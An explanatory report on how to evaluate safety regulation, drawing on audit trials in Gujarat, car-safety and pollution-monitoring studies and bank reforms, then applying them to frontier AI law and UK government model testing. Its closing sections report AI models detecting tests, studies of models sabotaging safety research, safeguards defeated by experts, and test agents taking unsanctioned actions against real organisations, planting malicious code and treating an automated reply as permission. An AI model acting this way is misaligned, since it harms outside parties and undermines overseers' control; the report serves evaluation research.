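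Inspections can improve safety only if inspectors report what they find. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much the accuracy of auditors' reports depends on who pays them. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Auditors needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

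The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and put 233 of them under a new system for two years. The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these plants by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy by paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks and 35,000 rupees to the worst quarter.

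The researchers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the re-checks found that only 41% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant complies without attracting attention.

| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
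| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

*Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.*

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. Because the same firms did both sets of audits, a lack of skill cannot explain the false reports.

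The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. An official who looked only at the compliance rate would have concluded that the reform had not reduced pollution.

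Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because truthful reports exposed mainly those plants to severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above 10 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once and cannot say how much each contributed. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since auditors reported much more pollution when it began, but this pay was not randomized separately from the other changes that year. The average fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Two years may also be too short to see whether re-checkers would start colluding with auditors. Duflo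 and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300.

### What inspectors know

While the audit trial was running, the same researchers tested whether Gujarat's pollution regulator could achieve more by sending its own staff out more often. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, a lottery assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 was to have at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. An engineer and a scientist made each visit. The regulator could not choose which plants received the extra visits.

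The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) suggest in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the extra visits were poorly targeted, because they found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials had chosen themselves. Given how the regulator punished violations, a visit to a moderately dirty plant would rarely have led to a penalty large enough to make compliance worthwhile.

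To estimate the value of the officials' choices, the researchers built a mathematical model of how the regulator chooses which plants to visit. They found that when officials chose, half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, the visits that officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, because no group of plants in the experiment received extra visits chosen by officials.

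Even so, Duflo and colleagues judged that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and calculated that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Years of false audit reports had probably made that information worse. More training would have done little for Gujarat's auditors, who knew how to take an accurate reading but often had no reason to report it. The officials wanted to find the worst plants but had only a rough idea of where they were, so better information would have made their visits more effective. The result also fits Gailmard and Patty's theory that discretion is worth giving to informed officials.

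### A lottery among seven developers

An AI regulator that copied these trials would soon have too few companies to choose from. Suppose the European AI Office supervised seven frontier developers and randomly chose three for extra inspections. A year later, independent testers would rank all seven by how well their safeguards resist attack.

The lottery can choose three developers from seven in 35 equally likely ways. If the inspections had no effect, the probability that it picked the three that finish on top is 1/35, or about 0.03. This is the smallest one-sided p-value (one that counts only improvements) the trial can produce, however much good the inspections do. The p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the inspected developers take all three top places. If an uninspected developer finishes third and an inspected one fourth, the p-value rises to 2/35, or 0.057.

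Repeating the random draw each year would add data, but the years would not be independent. The California firms stayed safer for at least five years after an inspection, so a developer inspected in 2027 would be a poor comparison for one inspected in 2028. Developers also hire one another's staff, so those not inspected would hear what the inspectors had asked. Both problems would make the inspections look less effective than they were.

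Even with hundreds of developers, such a trial would measure only the effect of extra inspections, because all the developers would be under the same law. Levine acknowledged that his study similarly could not measure how the threat of an inspection affects workplaces that inspectors don't visit.

### What a regulator can still draw at random

Seven developers may still produce hundreds of test results and dozens of model versions, and a regulator can choose at random among those. The simplest method is to re-test a random sample of a developer's results. Suppose a developer submits 200 test results, 10 of them false, and the regulator repeats 40 chosen at random, the same 20% rate as in Gujarat. The chance of catching at least one false result is about 90%. If only one result is false, the chance drops to 20%, so a regulator worried about a single well-hidden failure needs staff who can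 guess which results are likely to be false.

Re-testing a model is in one respect easier than re-testing a factory, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, while a factory's wastewater may change in the ten days between an audit and a re-check. The regulator would need that copy, along with the settings and software tools the developer used. It would also have to decide beforehand how big a discrepancy counts as a false claim, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers in Gujarat faced a similar problem and divided each gap between audit and re-check by the normal variation in that pollutant.

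A regulator can also choose at random which model versions to examine and when. Gujarat's auditors made appointments, which gave plants a chance to switch on their pollution controls for the day. A developer that knows which version the regulator will test can similarly prepare that version for the test. Choosing at random from a list of the developer's versions, including any that only its own staff use, would make this harder, provided the list is complete.

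Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder, because it requires a pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and probably far fewer organisations can test a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues recommend assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they surely would with a frontier developer. If only two or three auditors were available, a lottery would add little, but the regulator could still set the fee, collect it from the developer and re-check the auditor's work. These measures matter for laws such as the EU's Omnibus, under which developers pay for some outside tests.

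These lotteries could also show whether re-testing makes developers more truthful. A regulator could divide each developer's risk areas at random into two halves, announce that it will re-test claims in one half, and later re-test a sample from both. The difference in false claims would estimate the announcement's effect, but would probably understate it, because people who expect scrutiny in one area may take more care in others. Duflo and colleagues saw tentative signs of this at plants under the old system, where auditors reported more accurately after the researchers had recently re-checked their work at such plants.

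Choosing every check at random would waste what officials know, as the inspection trial suggests. Choosing some at random would let the regulator measure how much that knowledge helps. Suppose officials choose 40 checks and find serious problems in 12 (30%), while 20 random checks turn up 2 (10%). The gap would suggest that the officials know where to look, although with so few checks it could be partly luck. If the two rates were equal, the officials would be doing no better than chance. The random checks would also give a fair estimate of how common serious problems are, which the other checks cannot do because officials choose them where they expect problems.

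These trials require a legal right to test models. The AI Office can evaluate a model when a developer's documents are inadequate, but it is unclear whether it could do so solely because the model was randomly selected. California's officials would need a new law or the developer's consent.

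## Before-and-after studies of safety rules

Legislators usually apply a safety rule to every company on the same day, rather than to a randomly chosen group. Anyone who wants to know the rule's effect therefore has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

In the crudest before-and-after studies, researchers assume that injuries would have stayed the same without the rule. They attribute the whole change in injuries to the rule, including any part due to better medicine or a recession. Comparing places that have the rule with places that don't avoids this problem, but the two groups may have differed from the start.

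Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Suppose one state requires guards on factory machines and its neighbour does not.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| State without the rule | 80 | 64 | −16 |

*Injuries per 10,000 workers (invented numbers).*

In a before-and-after comparison, the rule appears to have prevented 30 injuries. Comparing the two states afterwards makes the rule look harmful, because the state with guards still has more injuries. Difference-in-differences subtracts the neighbour's fall of 16, on the assumption that the same fall would have happened without the rule, to give an estimate of 14 injuries prevented.

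This works only if injuries in the two states would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Nobody can observe that, though researchers can check whether the states moved together in earlier years. They also have to decide whether "parallel" means the same change in number or in percentage. The neighbour's injuries fell by 16, or 20%. If the first state's would also have fallen by 20% without the rule, they would have dropped to 80, and the rule prevented only 10. The method fails if the rule changes behaviour in the comparison group, for example because a manufacturer with plants in both states fits guards in both. Such effects on the comparison group are the main difficulty in using the method for frontier AI.

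### How the American car regulator counts lives saved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for American cars, began evaluating its standards in 1975 and had published 82 evaluations by June 2014. Kahane (2015) combined their results for the agency in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*.

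A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of NHTSA's safety rules. Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile travelled fell 81% between 1960 and 2012, but over the same years governments built motorways and campaigned against drunk driving, ambulances became faster, and the share of young drivers shrank. NHTSA therefore evaluates one technology at a time. Its staff take models that received the technology and compare vehicles built just before the change with those built just after it, often two model years on each side, because these vehicles are otherwise much alike. The staff then adjust for remaining differences, for instance by using a control group of crashes that the technology could not have affected. The result is an estimated percentage reduction in deaths.

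To combine the percentages, Kahane gives the example of 1,000 drivers killed in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology and no seat belts.

| Technology added | Reduction in deaths | Deaths left | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point seat belt, if worn | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal air bag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

These percentages can be applied one after another because NHTSA measured each technology in cars that already had the earlier ones. The actual calculation works backwards from the 381 deaths recorded in modern cars, removing the effect of the newest technology first. Dividing 381 by 0.747, the share of deaths that air bags do not prevent, gives the 510 deaths that would have happened without them.

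Kahane repeated this for every recorded death, extended the analysis to the years before 1975, and estimated that the technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of them. By 2012 the technologies had cut the risk of death by 56%. All other factors together had cut it by 57%, so a comparison that credited the whole fall to safer vehicles would have greatly overstated their effect.

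The method can also show that a technology does not work. Of the 44 technologies that NHTSA had evaluated, 37 had a measurable benefit and 31 reduced deaths. Four-wheel antilock brakes prevented crashes but did not reduce deaths overall. Despite ample data, NHTSA found no significant benefit from locks on the folding seat backs of two-door cars, which a federal standard requires.

Kahane's total for the technologies overstates what the rules achieved, because it includes the effects of equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it, such as better door locks in the 1960s, and of improvements that no standard ever required. The same problem arises with AI developers that wrote safety frameworks before California required them to. Seat belts also saved few lives until people wore them. The annual number of lives saved by all the technologies more than doubled between 1984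 and 1988, mainly because states began requiring people to wear belts that had been in their cars for years.

Kahane calls one step in the calculation a "leap of faith". If 100 people died wearing belts in a type of crash where belts halve the risk of death, he assumes that another 100 survived because of their belts, although nobody can identify them. He also assumes that people would have driven the same way without the technologies.

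These evaluations take time, even with a federal record of every fatal crash since 1975. By 2002, some cars had electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, but NHTSA had to leave it out of its 2004 estimate because those cars had not yet been in enough crashes to evaluate it. If an AI regulator waited as long, developers would already have retired the models whose safeguards it was evaluating.

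### Whether drivers use up the safety they gain

In 1975, the year NHTSA's evaluations began, the economist Sam Peltzman challenged the assumption that driving stays the same, arguing that people who feel better protected take more risks. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he examined federal requirements from the mid to late 1960s, including seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns, and found that they had not reduced deaths at all. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) described the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

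If a device cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, but drivers respond by having 25% more crashes, just as many drivers die as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If they have 10% more crashes, driver deaths still fall by 12%, but deaths of pedestrians, whom the device does not protect, could rise by 10%. NHTSA's method could miss much of this. For a device that protects people in a crash, the agency measures how many die once a crash has happened, and under its model a driver who survived a crash caused by overconfidence would count as a life saved.

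Peltzman looked instead at trends in published death figures, which reflect any extra crashes along with everything else that affects road deaths, so his result depended on how well he had allowed for the economy and other influences. Robertson (1977) disputed the result in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noting that several researchers had found that seat belts and the designs manufacturers adopted to meet the standards greatly reduced occupant deaths.

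Later economists mostly found less offsetting than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but concluded that the direct engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, judged the effect important, though their estimates were imprecise. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observed that most tests had found some offsetting but had used aggregate data, such as national totals, which cannot show how individual drivers behave.

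The case for complete offsetting is weak, but some offsetting is plausible. An AI developer could likewise respond to better safeguards by releasing a more capable model or letting it work with less supervision. A regulator that measured only how many attacks the safeguards stopped would miss the added risk from those changes.

### Behaving well on test days

All these methods need measurements of the outcome that are hard to game. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on particulates, and many of the monitors run only one day in six to save money. A site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the monitoring dates in advance.

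Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, checked the other five days using satellite measurements covering 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. The air contained 1.6% more particulates on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's reading had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution had been far below the limit.

Zou then looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one. He found none around sites that monitored every day, and the gap disappeared around 490 sites after they stopped monitoring. Using difference-in-differences, he compared these closed sites with sites in the same state that stayed open. After the closures, pollution rose on the days when the closed monitors would have been running and barely changed on other days. This suggests that pollution was normal on unmonitored days and that people had been suppressing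 it on monitored days.

Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. On days when monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. This increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. At sites that monitored one day in three, the average gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. More frequent checks may therefore remove much of the incentive to game the schedule, although Zou still found some gaming at sites far from a daily monitor.

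Officials can also choose when a monitor is out of service. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for suspiciously timed shutdowns and found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

Volkswagen automated this kind of gaming with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and ran its diesel cars' pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, and the EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015. Until then, anyone comparing laboratory results from before and after the emission limits took effect would have concluded that the limits were working well.

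The European Union had begun preparing a road test before the scandal, and from September 2017 it required new types of car to pass one. A road test gives regulators a measurement closer to what people breathe, and driving conditions vary too much for software to recognise a fixed routine. That variation also makes results less precise, and at first the EU allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

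An AI regulator faces a similar problem, since some models can detect when someone is testing them. Zou and the West Virginia researchers found the gaming because they had measurements that did not depend on the official test.

### Regulators who evaluate their own reforms

Bank regulators have had to evaluate rules meant to prevent disasters almost as rare as those AI laws are meant to prevent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies agreed on reforms for banks that are "too big to fail", meaning that governments feel forced to rescue them because their collapse would do so much damage. When lenders expect a rescue, they charge these banks too little interest, and the banks take too much risk. The reforms made these banks hold more capital to absorb losses, tightened supervision and gave authorities a procedure, known as resolution, for winding up or restructuring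 a failing bank without taxpayers' money.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, evaluated the reforms. Its working group could not observe the risk of a crisis directly and had few failures of large banks to study. It therefore asked what else ought to change if the reforms worked. The FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), a draft for consultation, reported on these indicators among others:

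| Indicator | Expected if the reforms work | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capital as a share of risk | Higher | Rose, and by more at the banks covered |
| Advantage in borrowing costs | Smaller | Fell after 2012, but no lower than before the crisis |
| Price of insurance against default | Depends more on the bank's risk | Became more sensitive to risk |
| Credit ratings | No assumption of a rescue | Agencies dropped the assumption in several countries |
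| Profits relative to other banks | Lower | Fell |
| Corporate structure | Easier to wind up | Largest banks still averaged over 1,000 subsidiaries |

Most of these moved in the right direction, but the FSB warned that it could not always attribute the changes to the reforms. Other rules had changed at the same time, and interest rates were unusually low. The years before the reforms were also a poor baseline because they included the crisis and a period before it when investors had underestimated risk. The working group partly addressed these problems by comparing countries, and found that big banks' borrowing advantage tended to be smaller where governments had carried out more of the reforms. But this evidence is suggestive at best, because governments choose how far to reform.

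In its final report, the FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced risk without material side effects and had benefited society overall. It also noted that obstacles to winding up big banks remained, that the public had too little information about how resolution would work, and that some lending may have shifted to companies outside the banking system. In its 2020 draft, the FSB had also reported that governments were still using public money to support smaller failing banks.

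The evaluators came from the authorities that had designed and carried out the reforms, although six academic experts commented on the methods. An outside critique of the draft, *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, acknowledged progress but identified serious gaps in the arrangements for winding up multinational banks and funding them during the process. It also expressed doubt that the political problems of bank resolution had been solved.

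Credit Suisse, a bank on the global list, failed in March 2023. The Swiss authorities arranged a publicly supported takeover by its rival UBS instead of using the resolution procedure. The FSB (2023) maintained that the procedure was sound but said it needed an effective temporary source of public cash. Three American banks outside the global list failed in the same year, and the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) acknowledged that such banks could still threaten the wider system. The higher capital that the 2021 evaluation had measured was real, but investors' expectations were weak evidence of whether governments would let a giant bank go through resolution.

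An AI regulator could use indicators as the FSB did, but the FSB had decades of market prices set by people who lose money if they misjudge a bank. No comparable market price reflects the risk of a catastrophe from frontier AI.

### Measuring the cost but not the protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to get permission for many uses of personal data and to let people see and erase the data held about them. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the regulation drove about a third of apps out of the store and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Using a mathematical model of the market, they estimated that the regulation would reduce both app use and the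 value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

These figures may overstate the harm from the GDPR. Google was removing low-quality apps from its store during the same period, and counts of departing apps do not distinguish those removals from exits caused by the law. It is also hard to find a comparison group of apps that the GDPR clearly did not affect, because apps from anywhere can reach European users.

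The study also puts no value on the law's benefits. European apps became less intrusive, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the NBER, the American research organisation that published the paper. Janßen and colleagues did not estimate what this change in company behaviour was worth, and wrote that "whatever the privacy benefits" the costs were substantial. A law can look like a pure loss in such a study even if it does exactly what legislators wanted, because it is far easier to count apps that vanished than misuses of data that never happened.

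An evaluation of the AI Act could easily repeat this pattern. Researchers can count how many days a developer delays a European release and estimate the lost sales, but they cannot count the attacks that extra testing prevented. A fair evaluation would at least also include a measure of safety, such as how many serious weaknesses the developer fixed during the delay.

### Natural experiments in AI law

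In a natural experiment, events rather than researchers determine which people or companies a rule affects and which it doesn't. Frontier AI seems to offer several natural experiments, but nobody appears to have published a study that uses one to test whether a frontier safety law reduced risk.

Researchers often evaluate state laws by comparing states where they start at different times, but this method is hard to apply to frontier AI. A frontier developer does not train a separate model for each state, and the safety framework it wrote for California also describes the model it sells in Texas. California's law starts a year before New York's, but both require the same frameworks and transparency reports, so New York's start date will add little evidence about those requirements. New York's rule-making office and Illinois's independent audits are new, but if an audit leads a developer to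 fix a weakness, users everywhere benefit and no unaffected state remains for comparison.

Regulators could also compare developers just above California's $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, since the two groups should be similar. But there are probably only a handful of these developers, so one unusual company could decide the result.

Comparing European releases with releases elsewhere has the same problem as comparing states. The more a law also affects releases elsewhere, the more the comparison underestimates its effect. Suppose a developer sells the same models in Europe and the United States. It tested each new model for 10 days in 2025 and, solely because of the AI Act, tests each one for 30 days in 2027. Testing has increased by 20 days in both places, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero, even though the law caused the entire increase.

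Researchers could still compare features that developers can set country by country, such as which tools a chatbot may use or which requests it refuses. They could send the same requests from European and American accounts before and after a new European rule takes effect. If refusals of dangerous requests rose only in Europe, the rule would be a likely cause. This comparison would not require the developer's cooperation, but it would not detect changes to the model itself.

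The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, which gives a clear date for a before-and-after study of developers' conduct, but the effect of enforcement would be hard to isolate. The duties had already applied for a year, so developers that prepared early would show little change in August even if the prospect of fines had motivated them. The break-in at Hugging Face also happened only weeks before the powers began. If developers contained their agents more tightly that autumn, they may have feared the Commission, another break-in or both.

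One way to separate these causes is to track how many people at the same company test for risks that the AI Act covers and how many test for other risks. An industry-wide rise in caution should increase both numbers, while the law should mainly increase the first. But if a developer moved two testers from uncovered to covered risks, the first number would rise by two and the second would fall by two, a difference of four even though the developer had hired no one. Researchers would therefore also have to report the total number of testers.

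AI models become more capable over time, which complicates every before-and-after comparison. NHTSA keeps other changes small by comparing cars built at most a few years apart, but two AI models released a few months apart can differ in almost everything. Testers can avoid this problem by switching a safeguard on and off in the same model. Suppose 1,000 test attacks succeed against a model without safeguards. If a filter stops 60% of them and a monitoring system catches half of the remaining 400, 200 still succeed. As with Kahane's air bags, testers would have to measure the monitoring system's effect with the filter already running.

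This method is the most promising of the group because it does not need a state or company outside the law for comparison. However, attackers learn to get around a filter, whereas a collision does not adapt to an air bag, so testers would have to repeat the measurements. The method also measures only what the safeguard does, not whether the developer would have installed it without the law. To determine that, a researcher needs to know what the developer was doing before the law and why the developer changed its practice.

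### The records to collect now

NHTSA could look back at old crashes because somebody had recorded them. Developers replace models and revise documents so quickly that much of the equivalent evidence for AI may disappear unless regulators or institutes save it. The most useful records would be:

- dated copies of every safety framework, including the versions that developers have replaced;
- release dates in Europe and elsewhere, with any features that the developer withheld or changed;
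- the tests behind each release decision, who ran them, how long they took and whether a result caused a delay;
- working copies of older models and their safeguards, so that testers can later apply the same attacks to old and new versions;
- usage figures, counted in the same way each year;
- internal decisions to add or drop a safeguard, with the reasons staff gave at the time.

Outsiders can collect the framework versions and release dates today. Collecting anything else requires legal powers or help from developers. Storing working copies of models would also create a risk of theft. Developers could keep the copies themselves, under an obligation not to delete them. Regulators would also need technical staff to specify what to preserve.

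The "before" period for the Commission's enforcement powers has already ended, but New York's officials have until the end of December 2026 to record how developers behave before the RAISE Act applies. They could also publish in advance which measures they will compare and how large a change would count as success, so that nobody can choose the most flattering measure afterwards.

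## Government tests of AI models

Government institutes test many frontier models, often before release, so some of the measurements needed for a before-and-after study already exist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests since November 2023. Its results show how fast dangerous abilities have grown and how long it takes an expert to get past some safeguards, but not whether a law affected either.

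### How an institute runs a test

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, developers that agree to a test let AISI send requests to a model through an online interface, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. AISI often cannot retrain the model, which an attacker with a stolen copy could do, so its results may understate what the model can do.

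The simplest tasks have one checkable answer, such as a string of text that a model can read only after breaking into a practice computer. AISI has used 70 of these narrow cyber tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. Each model gets five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments it reads and writes) per attempt. In a larger exercise, called a cyber range, the model attacks a whole simulated network over many steps. In biology, AISI asks models to write laboratory instructions and grades the instructions on a 10-point scale. It has tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory.

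To interpret the scores, AISI compares models with people. Biologists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on its biology questions, and by 2025 the best models scored roughly 61%. AISI also measures how much models help beginners. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for one virology procedure as non-experts with only the internet. If 20% of people would succeed with the internet alone, about 54% would succeed with a model.

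A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so AISI usually repeats each task 10 times. It calculates a success rate for each task and averages these rates. To estimate the uncertainty in that average, it divides the standard deviation of the rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation were 0.4 across 70 tasks, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. Adding new tasks would reduce the standard error more reliably than repeating the same ones, but would take far more work.

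AISI names the models in its articles on individual releases, but its trends report does not identify models or companies. This prevents outsiders from checking whether the developers with the strongest safeguards also have the strictest legal duties. AISI also withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks, which keeps attackers and developers from obtaining them.

### Ability, safeguards and unprompted behaviour

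Institutes measure three different things:

- Capability is what a model can do when testers try to get the best performance out of it, usually with the developer's filters off.
- Safeguard strength is how much effort a skilled person needs to get past the filters when they are on.
- Unprompted behaviour is what a model does when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong but it has the opportunity.

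Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested the behaviour of four of Anthropic's Claude models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. In one test, they gave the models research work in which the models could have sabotaged safety studies. In a second, they placed the models partway through work where sabotage had already begun, to see whether the models would continue it.

The effects of laws such as California's SB 53 should show up in safeguards and behaviour rather than in capability, because these laws do not limit what a model can do.

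### Cyber capability across releases

The measure AISI has used longest to compare model releases is the length of cyber task a model can complete. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed people on over a third of the tasks. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster rate. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

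Scores on the cyber ranges have risen similarly. One range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Another, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones". It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

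AISI then spent five months building "Zero Energy", a better-protected network with no intentional way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
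| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 6 successes against 3 more than a third of the time. The Zero Energy result is firmer, since 12 successes in 12 imply a true rate of at least 74%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

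Zero Energy was still easier to break into than a well-defended company. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), nobody was watching for intruders, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

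### How long safeguards last

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert needs to find an attack that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. For biological misuse, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025.

The 40-fold rise is the closest anyone has come so far to measuring the outcome of a frontier safety rule, but it covers only two systems and one of the risks that AI systems are best protected against. AISI found that basic, widely available attacks worked on other recent systems, and that protection against other kinds of misuse was much weaker. It has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. In 2026 an attack on GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the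 safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

The time needed to defeat a model's safeguards also depends on who is attacking. Suppose a team defeats a model in two hours in 2025. In 2027, an equally experienced team that has never seen that model defeats it in one hour, because its tools are better, and takes six hours to defeat a new model. The 2025 team would have needed about 12 hours for the new model, so the safeguards have improved about sixfold. An official who didn't retest the old model would compare six hours with two and credit the developer with only a threefold improvement. This mistake matters less to the public, because the attackers they face in 2027 have the better tools too.

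Strong safeguards on one company's model protect people only until a model without them can do the same things. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' weights, so anyone can strip out the safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A law that strengthened every closed model's safeguards might delay some kinds of misuse by months rather than prevent them, though defenders can use those months to repair their systems.

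### Counting unsanctioned actions

In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, having deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In one case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

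| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. If the runs had been independent, two equally well-behaved models would have shown a gap this large by chance only about 2% of the time. AISI had also worded the task wrongly in some runs, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules.

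Test conditions can greatly change the rate of incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is one in 47,000, compared with one in 12 of AISI's runs. Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be sealed, while AISI's were open to the internet, so the figures are little evidence of which organisation's models were safer.

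AISI later examined the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, where agents could not reach real people. It counted complete supply-chain attacks, which spread malicious code through software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

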